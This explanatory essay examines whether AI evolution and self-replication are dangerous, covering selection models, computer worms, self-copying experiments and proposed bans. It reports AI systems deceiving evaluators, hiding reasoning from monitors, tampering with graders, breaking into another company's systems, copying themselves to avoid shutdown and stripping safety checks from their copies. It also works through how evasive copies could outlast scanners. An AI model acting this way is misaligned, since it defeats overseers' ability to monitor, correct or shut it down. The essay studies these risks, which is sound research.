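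They also describe experiments closer to the traits that Hendrycks fears. Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. This deception did not come from selection among inherited variants, because each agent changed itself. Vallinder and Hughes came closer to selection in a game where agents could donate to one another. The most successful half survived each generation and gave advice to newcomers. Over ten generations under the same rules, cooperation increased among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those using GPT-4o. Without a control in which survivors were chosen at random, it is hard to know how much of either change came from selection.

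### Harris's model of self-designing AI

In these experiments, people or fixed instructions determined how new variants arose. In Harris's model, the programs design their own successors. The model follows the amount $y_n$ of each program $n$:

$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

Here $f_m$ is the fitness of program $m$, set by the resources people give its descendants, and $Q_{nm}$ is the probability that $m$ designs $n$ as its successor. People control $f$ but not $Q$.

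Fitness need not rise. In the simplest case, each program can design only one successor, so the tree of possible designs is a single line. Fitness could fall towards zero along that line, and people could not stop the decline by moving resources, because there would be no other branch to move them to.

Even where branches compete, the program with the highest fitness today may not win, so judging a variant by how fast it spreads at first can be misleading. Suppose program A leaves three descendants, but every later program in its line leaves only one. Program B leaves two, and so does every program descended from it. After one generation A is ahead three to two, but after ten generations B's line has 1,024 members and A's still has three. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the "lineage exponent", which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

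Harris proves that average fitness will approach its highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and the programs satisfy a condition he calls *$\eta$-locking*. This condition requires every program to have at least some fixed probability, $\eta$, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever designs copies of itself. Once a good program appears, its locked copies preserve it, however bad its other successors are. Unlocked programs keep losing a fraction $\eta$ of their offspring to locked lines, so even the best of them multiply more slowly than locked programs of nearly maximum fitness. Locked programs eventually make up almost the entire population.

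This result complicates the idea that exact copying is the safe kind of replication. The locked lines cannot evolve, much like Hintze's frozen lineages, but their presence guarantees that selection among all the lines reaches the highest fitness. A weaker condition, that each program has a fixed chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, does not guarantee this, and average fitness can keep fluctuating.

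Reaching maximum fitness is only good news if fitness measures what people want. Harris splits it into two parts that programs inherit independently:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

Fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who allocate resources. Under the same conditions as before, the population approaches the maximum of both. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 2. A perfectly capable, honest program has a fitness of 10, while an equally capable program that is also maximally deceptive has 12. If both copy themselves exactly and start in equal numbers, deceptive programs will outnumber honest ones by about 95 to one after 25 generations.

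The result depends on deception increasing fitness. Boudry argues that deception currently reduces fitness, because AI companies respond to it by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. This is true of the deception they detect, but any they miss can still increase fitness, so retraining may reduce the amount of deception while making what remains harder to find.

Harris suggests allocating resources by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but Harris accepts that programs could still exploit the criteria. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that erased markers from its logs was exploiting an automated check.

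A high average would not rule out a disaster either, because if a single program can do unlimited harm, expected harm can remain enormous even as such programs become very rare. The model also leaves out much that could matter in practice. Its programs do not communicate, borrow code from other lines, or change their designs in response to what people do.

### Control that selects for evasion

Müller and colleagues argue that attempts to control evolving AI will undermine themselves. In a passage Boudry quotes from their original article, they say that control will select for the ability to evade it "unless 100% efficient", just as widespread antibiotic use promotes resistance.

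A simple calculation shows how selection could spread a dangerous trait. Suppose a million copies of an AI system are spreading across the internet, and 100 of them carry a heritable change that hides them from a scanner. In each round, a sweep removes 99% of ordinary copies but only 10% of hidden ones, and then the survivors double. Ordinary copies shrink to 2% of their previous number each round, while hidden ones grow by 80%. After three rounds, about 590 copies remain, nearly 99% of them hidden. The clean-up would look like a success, but the population would pass a million again by round 16, and each sweep would then miss about 90% of it.

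The argument is right about which variants control favours, but "unless 100% efficient" overstates how effective control must be. If the scanner removed 60% of the hidden copies instead of 10%, their number would fall by a fifth each round even after doubling. They would still outlast the ordinary copies, but both types would die out. Control can be imperfect as long as it removes even the most evasive variant faster than the variant reproduces, and eliminates it before a more evasive one appears. Smallpox, the only human disease ever eradicated, disappeared even though vaccination never reached everyone.

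Boudry accepts that feral AI would probably be very hard to eliminate, for the reason Müller and colleagues give. He expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently, like the one between antibiotics and bacteria, with people using well-behaved AI to hunt feral AI.

Penalties can also encourage AI systems to feign compliance or evade control before any of them escapes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models people who restrict systems they judge to be acting for themselves, but who sometimes judge wrongly. In the model, weak penalties do not discourage systems from acting for themselves, while very strong ones make it worthwhile to appear compliant or evade control. Real compliance therefore does best only under intermediate penalties. This suggests that better evaluation may do more good than harsher punishment.

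The paper mentions two cases from real AI systems. In one, researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In the other, a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The first case resembles selection for evasion, although training adjusted one model rather than choosing among competing copies. The second shows that agents can already attack the controls on them, but it does not show that selection by earlier controls produced this behaviour.

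### Whether breeding for intelligence erodes control

Müller and colleagues claim that breeding AI for cognitive capacity erodes human control. Boudry responds with the example of chess engines. He holds that a desire to dominate comes from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection, not from intelligence.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes two meanings of "goal". One is the drives of an evolved animal, which persist in every situation and include an impulse to stay alive. The other is a programmed goal, a narrow target that depends on the context and involves no sense of self. He adds, following Drexler, that a modern AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that run briefly for separate tasks, with no lasting entity that could have drives.

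This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone creates ambition. It is less effective against the argument from selection, because evasion can spread without ambition. The hidden copies in the scanner example need no sense of self for this to happen, as long as their heritable traits affect how many copies survive. A loose collection of prompts and programs can have such traits as easily as a unified agent can.

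Intelligence also affects how well people can select. In their published reply, Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, but they do not work it out in detail. It might arise when a company chooses between an agent that asks permission before every major step and one that finishes the job alone. If the second is nearly always right, the company will probably keep it, and will have less practice at stopping it when it is wrong. Developers of chess engines never faced this choice, because they did not have to give the engines wider powers to get better moves.

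Boudry's figure of thousands of generations also seems too high for some traits. Accuracy in the token market collapsed within 25 rounds because the model could already answer briefly or at length, so selection only had to change which its prompt encouraged. A drive for self-preservation that no model yet has might well take thousands of generations to evolve, but selection could bring out an existing ability to mislead people much sooner.

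### What counts as deception

Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive people. Boudry thinks they misuse the word, which in biology means sending false information in a way that benefits the sender's survival or reproduction. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for the pattern became common because the pattern helped moths survive or reproduce. Boudry argues that a deployed language model is different because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools a user. It produces deceptive text because it learned from people who deceive, just as it will declare its love when given a part in a romance.

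Boudry's standard for Darwinian deception requires evidence that deceptive agents have outcompeted honest ones over many generations, that their deceptiveness is heritable, and that it increases fitness in the environment where selection takes place. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment meets only part of this standard. Agents that submitted false answers left more descendants, and the tendency was heritable. But giving false answers brought them no advantage, because a correct answer of the same length would have received the same reward.

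This standard can help decide whether deception has evolved, but it does not settle whether deception is dangerous. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or training. They add that systems could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. If so, deception could come before uncontrolled evolution and help start it.

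Boudry's claim that a model has no stake in deceiving people is also not always true. If a company keeps whichever version impresses its evaluators, and one version does so by misleading them, then its success at misleading them affects how many successors it has. Harris's model describes this situation, and the feedback works even if the AI doesn't know about it.

### Parasites that spare their hosts

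Even if selection produces evasive and deceptive AI, the damage could be limited. Boudry points out that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, that predators rarely eat all their prey, and that viruses often become less lethal over time. He sees no reason to expect feral AI to be different, unless it could improve itself so quickly that it won before anyone responded.

These precedents offer some comfort about extinction but much less about smaller disasters, since a disease can kill millions of people without threatening the species. The record is also biased, because a parasite that destroyed its only host would usually have disappeared with it, leaving nothing for biologists to study. And as Boudry notes, selection favours viruses that spread well, not necessarily mild ones, and how much harm they do depends on whether harm helps or hinders spreading.

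Parasites are also limited by their need for hosts. A parasite that runs out of hosts dies, which limits the damage it can do even though no parasite plans for the future. An AI system that depends on people to run power stations and repair computers would be in a similar position, but one that could maintain its own hardware would not. Boudry mentions as an exception that humans drove several large animal species to extinction in the late Pleistocene. This fits the pattern, because people had other food and their numbers did not fall along with those of their prey. Boudry answers that those animals faced a uniquely intelligent species, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI. This answer depends on the domesticated systems being at least comparable in ability and remaining on people's side.

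### When selection favours helping people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* examines this dependence mathematically. In its main model, each AI instance either uses some of its resources to perform a service for people or uses all of them to replicate. Instances inherit their lineage's probability of helping. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, hits every member of a lineage at once, and people restore some of the instances.

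Selection favours helping only if people direct their support towards the AI systems that help. If a healthier and richer human population supports all AI lineages equally, those that never help benefit just as much without giving anything up. Let $s$ be the probability that people support a helpful instance and $1-s$ the probability that they support an unhelpful one. Their accuracy is then $r = 2s - 1$, which is 0 if they choose at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.

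Suppose that helping costs an instance a fraction $c$ of its normal reproduction and that people add a fraction $B$ for each instance they reward. Selection favours a lineage that always helps if

$$rB \ge c$$

This resembles the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule that animals evolve to help relatives if the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost. In the AI model, the accuracy of targeting, $r$, takes the place of relatedness. If helping costs 10% and people are right 75% of the time, then $r$ is 0.5 and a reward of 20% is enough.

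Selection can favour some helping even without rewards, because it works as insurance. If people restore only helpful instances and a lineage cannot restore itself, a lineage that never helps will disappear at the first shock. When people provide restoration but no rewards, the best share of helpful instances is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}$$

or zero if this is negative, and one if it exceeds one. Here $p$ is the probability of a shock in each generation, $h_A$ is the lineage's ability to restore itself, and $h_H$ is people's ability to restore it. The second term is the protection that unhelpful instances receive by mistake. The third is the protection that the lineage can provide for itself.

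With a 2% chance of a shock and a 10% loss from helping, the share is 20% if people target perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself. If they target correctly 95% of the time, the share drops to about 15%, and below about 85.5% accuracy it is zero. Under perfect targeting, it also reaches zero once the lineage has a modest ability to restore itself, about a fifth as good as people's. Insurance therefore favours only a little help under these conditions.

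The calculation assumes that instances choose separately, so some members of a lineage can help while others do not. Copies of one model may instead act alike, in which case the best lineage would generally be one that always helps or one that never does. With the same numbers and no self-restoration, selection would then favour helping only if people were right about 99.4% of the time.

People can also stop doing their part in the arrangement. Checking AI systems and directing support to the helpful ones takes effort, but everyone benefits, so selection favours people who leave the work to others. If some of the benefit goes only to those who do the checking, the practice can survive, but only if enough people take part. If too few do, less checking leads to less helpful AI, which makes checking even less worthwhile.

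People may not survive even if AI sometimes helps them. In the model, AI activity affects human population growth more as AI becomes more abundant, so an AI population that helps people 15% of the time could still do more harm than good. If AI can grow without people restoring it, the human population can decline until no one is left. If AI needs people to restore it, it weakens as the human population shrinks, and the model never reaches human extinction. This second result matches what Boudry says about parasites, but it applies only to AI that remains dependent on people.

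The model assumes, rather than shows, that every AI instance working only for its own replication reduces human growth. A real system that copied itself using spare computing time might do no noticeable damage, at least until it began to compete with people for electricity and hardware.

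## Danger from copies that never change

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released an internet worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. By morning it had reached thousands of machines, and it kept copying itself onto them again until many became very slow.

Press accounts said that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, when the internet connected roughly 60,000. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces that number to MIT's estimate that 10% of its own machines were infected, a share that someone apparently applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet put the total at 1,000 to 3,000. The worm destroyed no files, so the cost was mainly lost computing and staff time, which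 the same researcher valued at between $100,000 and $10 million.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread far faster. It was 376 bytes long, about as much data as 60 words of English. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000 in all. It carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing flight cancellations, cash machine failures and interference with elections.

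Neither worm had to evolve to do this. Slammer's copies even competed for network capacity, which slowed the worm's growth. But they all carried the same code, so no variant could gain from the competition, and the selection term in the Price equation was zero. Read literally, the claim that replication is dangerous *only* when copies vary heritably and compete is false for computer programs, and there is no obvious reason it should be true for AI.

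A defender of the evolution criterion can argue more narrowly that copies that never change may cause trouble, but only evolving ones are dangerous on a large scale or for a long time. Whether that is right depends on how identical copies do harm and how easily people can stop them.

### How identical copies do harm

Both worms did harm because there were so many copies. A single copy of Slammer would have been a nuisance to one company, but tens of thousands disrupted whole networks. Identical AI agents could likewise overwhelm a service with requests that would be harmless one at a time. But the agents are much harder to copy than the worms were. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a language model that takes up about 119 gigabytes, over 300 million times as much as Slammer, and needs powerful graphics processors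 that few internet servers have.

Exact copying also reproduces every flaw. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, each with a 1% chance of mishandling a certain unusual request. If the agents have unrelated designs, about ten will probably fail. If they are identical and always respond alike, there is a 99% chance that none will fail and a 1% chance that all of them will. The average is ten failures in both cases, but a company can recover from ten failures much more easily than from a thousand at once. Real copies would not always fail together, because language models choose their words partly at random and work in different circumstances.

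Slammer had a shared flaw of this kind. Its programmers made mistakes in the code that picked addresses at random, so any one copy could reach only some of the internet. The worm as a whole still covered nearly all of it, because each copy started from a different number, taken from its host machine's clock. Copies can therefore behave differently without differing in anything they pass on.

Copying preserves a harmful goal just as well as it preserves a programming mistake. In one test in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) played the part of someone with bad intentions and added code telling an AI system to copy itself whenever someone tried to shut it down. The original did shut down, but by then a copy was running with the same added code. Exact copying preserved that code more reliably than copying with errors would have.

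Identical systems can also coordinate easily, because they use the same formats and interpret instructions in much the same way. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm controlled by a language model and released on an isolated test network. Its copies divided up the machines and shared what they learned. In one run, the researchers had accidentally left a file of administrator passwords in the worm's code. One copy found the file and shared the passwords, and the worm spread rapidly. The researchers then tried to stop every copy but missed one, which set off a second wave. The researchers had built the sharing system, so the experiment does not show that copies would organise unaided. Unrelated AI systems could share information in a similar way, but someone would first have to make them compatible.

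Finally, a system can learn during a run without changing its design. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of methods, whereas Guan and colleagues' worm examined each machine, worked out an approach and revised it when it failed, all without any change to its model's weights. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the network's 33 machines, in chains of up to seven generations. It also used published warnings to exploit three weaknesses made public after its model's training ended. Conditions favoured the worm, because the researchers had given every machine at least one weakness and installed no active defences.

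Strictly speaking, these copies were not always exact, because a new copy received its parent's list of the remaining machines. But the list described the network, not the worm, and the copies shared other discoveries, such as passwords. Selection cannot act on knowledge that every copy shares, even if that knowledge helps the population spread.

### Whether an unchanging copy is a fixed target

A replicator that never changes is much easier to fight, because whatever stops one copy should stop them all. For example, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had posted repairs for the Morris worm by the night of 3 November, about a day after its release, and most sites were free of it by the following evening. Guan and colleagues agree that repairing the flaws a worm exploits has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. But an evolving population might produce a variant that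 the repair does not stop. If this is the general pattern, evolving copies could cause a permanent problem rather than the temporary emergencies that exact copies cause.

Slammer is a test of this reply under nearly ideal conditions, because Microsoft had released a repair six months earlier and network operators could block the worm's traffic with almost no effect on anything else. Many operators blocked it within an hour, but by then the worm had reached nearly every machine it could infect. Moore and colleagues conclude that the blocking relieved congested networks but did nothing to limit the spread. They add that if the worm had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found.

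A repair also has to be supplied and installed. More than a month after the Morris worm, GAO reports, several software companies had still not supplied repairs for two of the flaws it had used. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and later that year NotPetya exploited the same flaw and did more than $10 billion of damage. According to Guan and colleagues, a repair had been available for months before either attack. Even after WannaCry, enough machines remained unrepaired for NotPetya to cause this damage.

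The fixed-target reply is therefore right that people can eventually stop an unchanging replicator, but that does not limit the harm it does before then. The reply is also weaker for AI. Repairing one flaw blocks a worm that can exploit only that flaw, but an AI worm can change its behaviour and look for another flaw without any change to its program.

Defenders might still detect an AI system that is copying itself by its large file transfers and unusual activity on graphics processors, although Air and colleagues point out that ordinary AI work produces both. In their experiments each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, which is far slower than Slammer. But they also cite a security company's estimate that organisations typically take ten days to detect an intrusion. That is enough time for at least 240 generations of copies, provided that the copies keep finding suitable machines.

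### Malware that changes its own code

Boudry mentions computer viruses, a kind of malicious software (malware), that were designed to mutate their own code to evade antivirus programs. This resembles evolution, but whether it is evolution depends on what the copies inherit.

Selection changes a population of copies only when they inherit their form from their parents. Suppose a computer virus can take ten equally common forms that all do the same thing, and an antivirus program recognises one of them. If every copy takes a form at random, whatever form its parent had, the program removes about 10% of the copies in each generation and the mix of forms never changes. If copies keep their parent's form, the recognised form disappears after one generation and the other nine spread without further losses.

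A virus that picks a new form at random each time it copies itself is still an exact replicator in the sense that matters for evolution, because all its copies inherit the same routine for changing form. But an antivirus program that looks for one form will miss the others, so it has to recognise something that all the forms share, such as what the virus does once it runs. The reply that exact replicators are a fixed target can therefore fail even without selection, because a programmer can design the variation to avoid detection.

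Where copies do inherit changes, antivirus programs can drive evolution. *Taking the redpill* (2011) compares the constant pressure that antivirus programs put on malware with the pressure that immune systems and antibiotics put on parasites. It also summarises earlier work by Iliopoulos, Adami and Ször, who concluded that new functions can't evolve in ordinary machine code for personal computers because too few mutations are harmless. Hintze's first lineage of self-reproducing language models had a similar problem, because nearly any change to its program code was fatal. Self-altering malware with such fragile code can probably change its appearance much more easily than its abilities.

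Malware as a whole has nevertheless gained many new abilities. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of its history to the way one community of plants and animals replaces another. He attributes the changes partly to competition between malicious programs and partly to coevolution with antivirus software. Programmers supplied most of the new designs. An attacker whose virus gets caught can study what gave it away and write a better one, so a line of malware can adapt even if no program in it ever mutates. This is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild, except that the attackers' opponents do much of the selection.

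Boudry finds the record reassuring because the contest has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and defenders have always updated their protection long before a virus reached every computer in the world. This is fair evidence that people can keep up with malware written by other people, although NotPetya did serious damage without causing a catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about AI worms, which can tailor an attack to each machine without waiting for a programmer. Guan and colleagues' worm also ran its model on the machines it had taken over, so each further infection cost the attacker nothing. Defenders can use AI too, and Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses, but nobody yet knows which side will benefit more.

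### How far AI systems can copy themselves

Researchers have tested AI self-copying on increasingly demanding tasks. In 2024, Pan and colleagues told two AI systems to start a working copy of themselves on the same computer, in ten trials each. The system built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded nine times and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1-70B five times. In one failed trial, a system accidentally shut down its own language model. The researchers also told the systems to have their copies make further copies, and this worked with both models.

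*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 systems. Each had to start a copy of itself in a separate computing environment, using access credentials that the researchers supplied. Eleven systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, including some with models small enough to run on a personal computer.

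RepliBench, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests the component skills separately, in 20 families of tasks such as obtaining computing resources and setting up a model. In 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, according to Air and colleagues. This standard is lenient, because an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time would meet it if its attempts were independent. RepliBench also never required a system to complete all the steps in sequence.

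Air and colleagues did require that, and their agents had to gain access to the second machine for themselves.

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Start a working copy on the same computer | 9 of 10 trials and 5 of 10 trials |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Start a working copy in a separate environment, with access supplied | 11 of 32 systems succeeded, the best in 70% of trials |
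| RepliBench, 2025 | Perform separate skills needed for replication | Better than even odds within ten attempts on 15 of 20 task families |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Gain access to a second machine and start a working copy there | 33% for the best open-weight model |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | The same, but installing a different model | 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, 33% for GPT-5.4 |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Spread through a test network for a week | An average of 20.4 of 33 machines |

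Claude and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead of copying themselves. Their results therefore measure skill at copying, not self-replication. That skill improved quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81% of the time. Air and colleagues' percentages leave out attempts in which the model refused the task, and some models refused often. The larger open-weight model they tested refused 77 times out of 124.

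In a separate demonstration, the best open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. But a population grows only if each copy more than replaces itself on average, which at a 33% success rate would take more than three attempts per copy.

Each target in these experiments had no defences and one simple weakness, which the agents knew where to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, told *The Guardian* that such test environments were like "soft jelly" and that the results would probably be less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. But the newest Claude and GPT models in the study came out in February and March 2026, so its success rates probably understate what current models can do.

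A system that can copy itself will not necessarily try to. Müller and colleagues cite the 2025 study by Pan and colleagues as evidence of self-replication "without explicit prompting". That happened in a separate scenario, in which a system working on another task discovered that people intended to shut it down. In the trials behind the main success rates, the researchers told the systems to replicate. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

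None of these experiments demonstrated evolution. Pan and colleagues' systems copied their own files, which Hintze classes as replication without evolution. Air and colleagues' open-weight models passed on the same weights and prompt. The agents did install their copies differently, and in some experiments the next agent started from exactly what the last one had left behind, so a few of these differences could have been inherited. With the larger open-weight model, the success rate dropped from 19% for the first copy in a chain to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. But the targets also changed, so the drop is not good evidence that copies got worse.

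Guan and colleagues' worm came closest to inherited change. It sometimes edited its own code without being told to. Several times, a new copy failed to start because a safety check malfunctioned, and the parent removed the check from the copy and launched it successfully. The copy then differed from its parent in a way that determined whether it could run. If the copy passed the edit on, this was heritable variation that affected fitness. For selection to follow, lines with the edit would have to outgrow lines without it, and a few repaired copies are far from that.

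### Exact copying as a gateway to evolution

Exact copying outside human control is a reason for concern even for someone who worries only about evolution. Müller and colleagues think it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario because it is already uncontrolled reproduction. Heritable differences can come later, for example when an agent edits its copy or when someone fine-tunes a stray copy and releases it again.

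How likely this is depends on how many copies the population makes before people eliminate it. Suppose one copy in a million carries a heritable change and still works. The chance that at least one such copy has appeared after $N$ copies is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$$

If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a working variant, the chance that at least one has appeared is about 0.1% after a thousand copies, 63% after a million and more than 99% after five million. The real rate is unknown. It could be practically zero for a system that only copies a file and checks the result, and far higher than one in a million for agents that rewrite their own code or pass on their memories. Most changes would give no advantage, so the first working variant would not necessarily spread.

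The company with ten thousand instances of one model could also get an altered copy, but it would still decide which file to copy next and could delete the altered one. Nobody makes that decision for copies that spread on their own. This lack of control makes exact copying a gateway, and people can lose control of copies that never change.

A population might also stay unchanged indefinitely, as Hintze's did after its members switched off their own mutation. Exact copying therefore makes evolution possible but not inevitable. However, if people waited for proof that variants had begun to compete, they would have to remove a population already beyond their control, and by then every incomplete attempt would favour the copies best at surviving it.

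## What a ban should name: copying, evolution or both

Most proposals would stop AI systems from copying themselves without permission, but few would stop people from copying the systems, so a company could still run as many identical instances as it liked. The proposals differ in what they count as copying and permission, and in whether they restrict the ability to self-copy or the act of doing so.

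### The wording of proposals

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of scientific meetings, issued its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing, listing limits that AI should never cross. One is that AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". This rule covers both "exact copies" and new systems "of similar or greater abilities". Anyone who accepts the evolution criterion would object to including exact copies, since they cannot evolve.

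The rule restricts an ability, so a system could break it without making a copy. Several open-weight models arguably have that ability already. In experiments, they launched working copies of themselves with little help after researchers told them to.

The words "similar or greater abilities" may also fail to cover a descendant that loses most of its ancestor's skills but still spreads well, as Tierra's parasites did after losing the code for copying. An AI agent that shrank until it could run on cheap computers might be far less capable than its ancestor and much harder to remove. A regulator could try to treat it as a copy, but it would be neither an exact copy nor similar in ability.

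Later proposals restrict acts. The World Economic Forum (2025) included "unauthorized self-replication" among the things AI systems must not do, alongside breaking into computers. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its web page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, lists Hendrycks among the signatories and offers examples without endorsing them. One example, quoted in Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, would prohibit deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". That wording puts the duty on whoever deploys the system and leaves laboratories free to study such systems.

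None of these definitions requires copies to differ or compete. But two restrict self-improvement, which is a heritable change if later copies receive it, so they cover part of what an evolution ban would.

Recent bills in the US Congress are based on capability or harm. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). They had not yet released the full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a banned system partly as one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The reference to easy modification matters here because it covers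 a system whose dangerous variant does not exist yet.

A draft federal bill from June 2026 instead defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. One test is a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports. This definition applies equally to a worm that never changes and a population that evolves, so legislators need not decide whether evolution is necessary for danger. But someone has to foresee the harm, which is difficult when the variants that would cause it do not exist yet.

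Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down dangerous models or limit how fast they run, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A company can carry out such an order on its own servers but not for copies running on other people's computers, so this power works only while replication is still under control.

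### The nanotechnology precedent

Engineers had a similar debate about molecular nanotechnology, which would build objects with molecular precision and might use tiny machines that copy themselves. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and a partner organisation sponsored a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety guidelines. Eric Drexler, the engineer whom Boudry quotes on selection in machine learning, took part.

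Version 3.7 of the guidelines, published in 2000, has separate rules for replication and evolution. Artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment", while evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system "is discouraged". The guidelines also discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories and ask that replicated information be "error free". The strictest rule therefore applies to replication in the wild, even by a machine that copies itself perfectly.

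The guidelines recommend preventing evolution by encrypting any blueprint that a self-replicating device carries. A small copying error might otherwise produce a slightly different machine that still works. With suitable encryption, the same error randomises the decoded instructions, so the offspring fails and selection has no working variants to favour. For AI files, the method would stop accidental errors from producing working variants, but an agent that can decrypt its own files can also edit them and encrypt the result.

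Another set of safeguards limits where or when a machine can reproduce. The machine might need an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, wait for broadcast instructions before it can build anything, or stop working on a fixed date. Some AI agents already depend on a company that hosts their model, and their copies stop working if it closes the account, but an agent that carries open weights does not need a hosting company for its model.

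The 2006 version, Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, separates the dangers more clearly. It repeats an earlier version's advice against building replicators that can survive mutation or evolve, and against building replicators that compete with living things or use them as raw material. Freitas and Merkle (2004) agreed with this advice in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* and set separate requirements for competition for resources and "Design for Nonevolvability". A machine that turned forests into exact copies of itself would comply with the rule against evolution but would still be a disaster.

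Freitas and Merkle also warn that an unchanged blueprint does not guarantee identical offspring. They quote Chris Phoenix, who describes a robot arm with a construction error that makes it build other arms with the same error, so the error is inherited even though the instructions have not changed. The same could happen with AI systems if an agent sets up each copy with the settings from its own computer. A faulty or useful setting could then pass from copy to copy while the weights stayed identical, and an inspector who compared only the weights would miss it.

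### Controlling replication

In their April 2026 article, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose three kinds of intervention, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library. They would "gate replication", treat model variants as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages. Each corresponds to one of the three conditions for evolution by natural selection, and removing any one condition would in principle stop it. Only control over replication would also stop a worm that copies itself exactly.

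According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller and colleagues would control replication by requiring human approval before an AI system deploys itself or hosts itself on a computer. They also call for licensing, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

Replication is easier to observe than heritable variation or selection. A new instance needs processors, memory and usually an account that somebody pays for, and cloud companies already keep records of these. An inspector can pick an instance and ask who approved it. The hardest case is an agent that uses a cloud model, because copying it may mean sending only a small folder of text and code. To the model's provider, the copy may look like an ordinary new customer.

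A permit to copy should also limit the total number of copies. Suppose a company lets an assistant start three copies, and each copy inherits the permission. After eight generations, the newest generation alone has 6,561 members, all allowed by one approval. The household assistant that started seventeen copies to fix a slow connection would be easy to regulate if its permit allowed twenty copies in total and none of those copies could start more.

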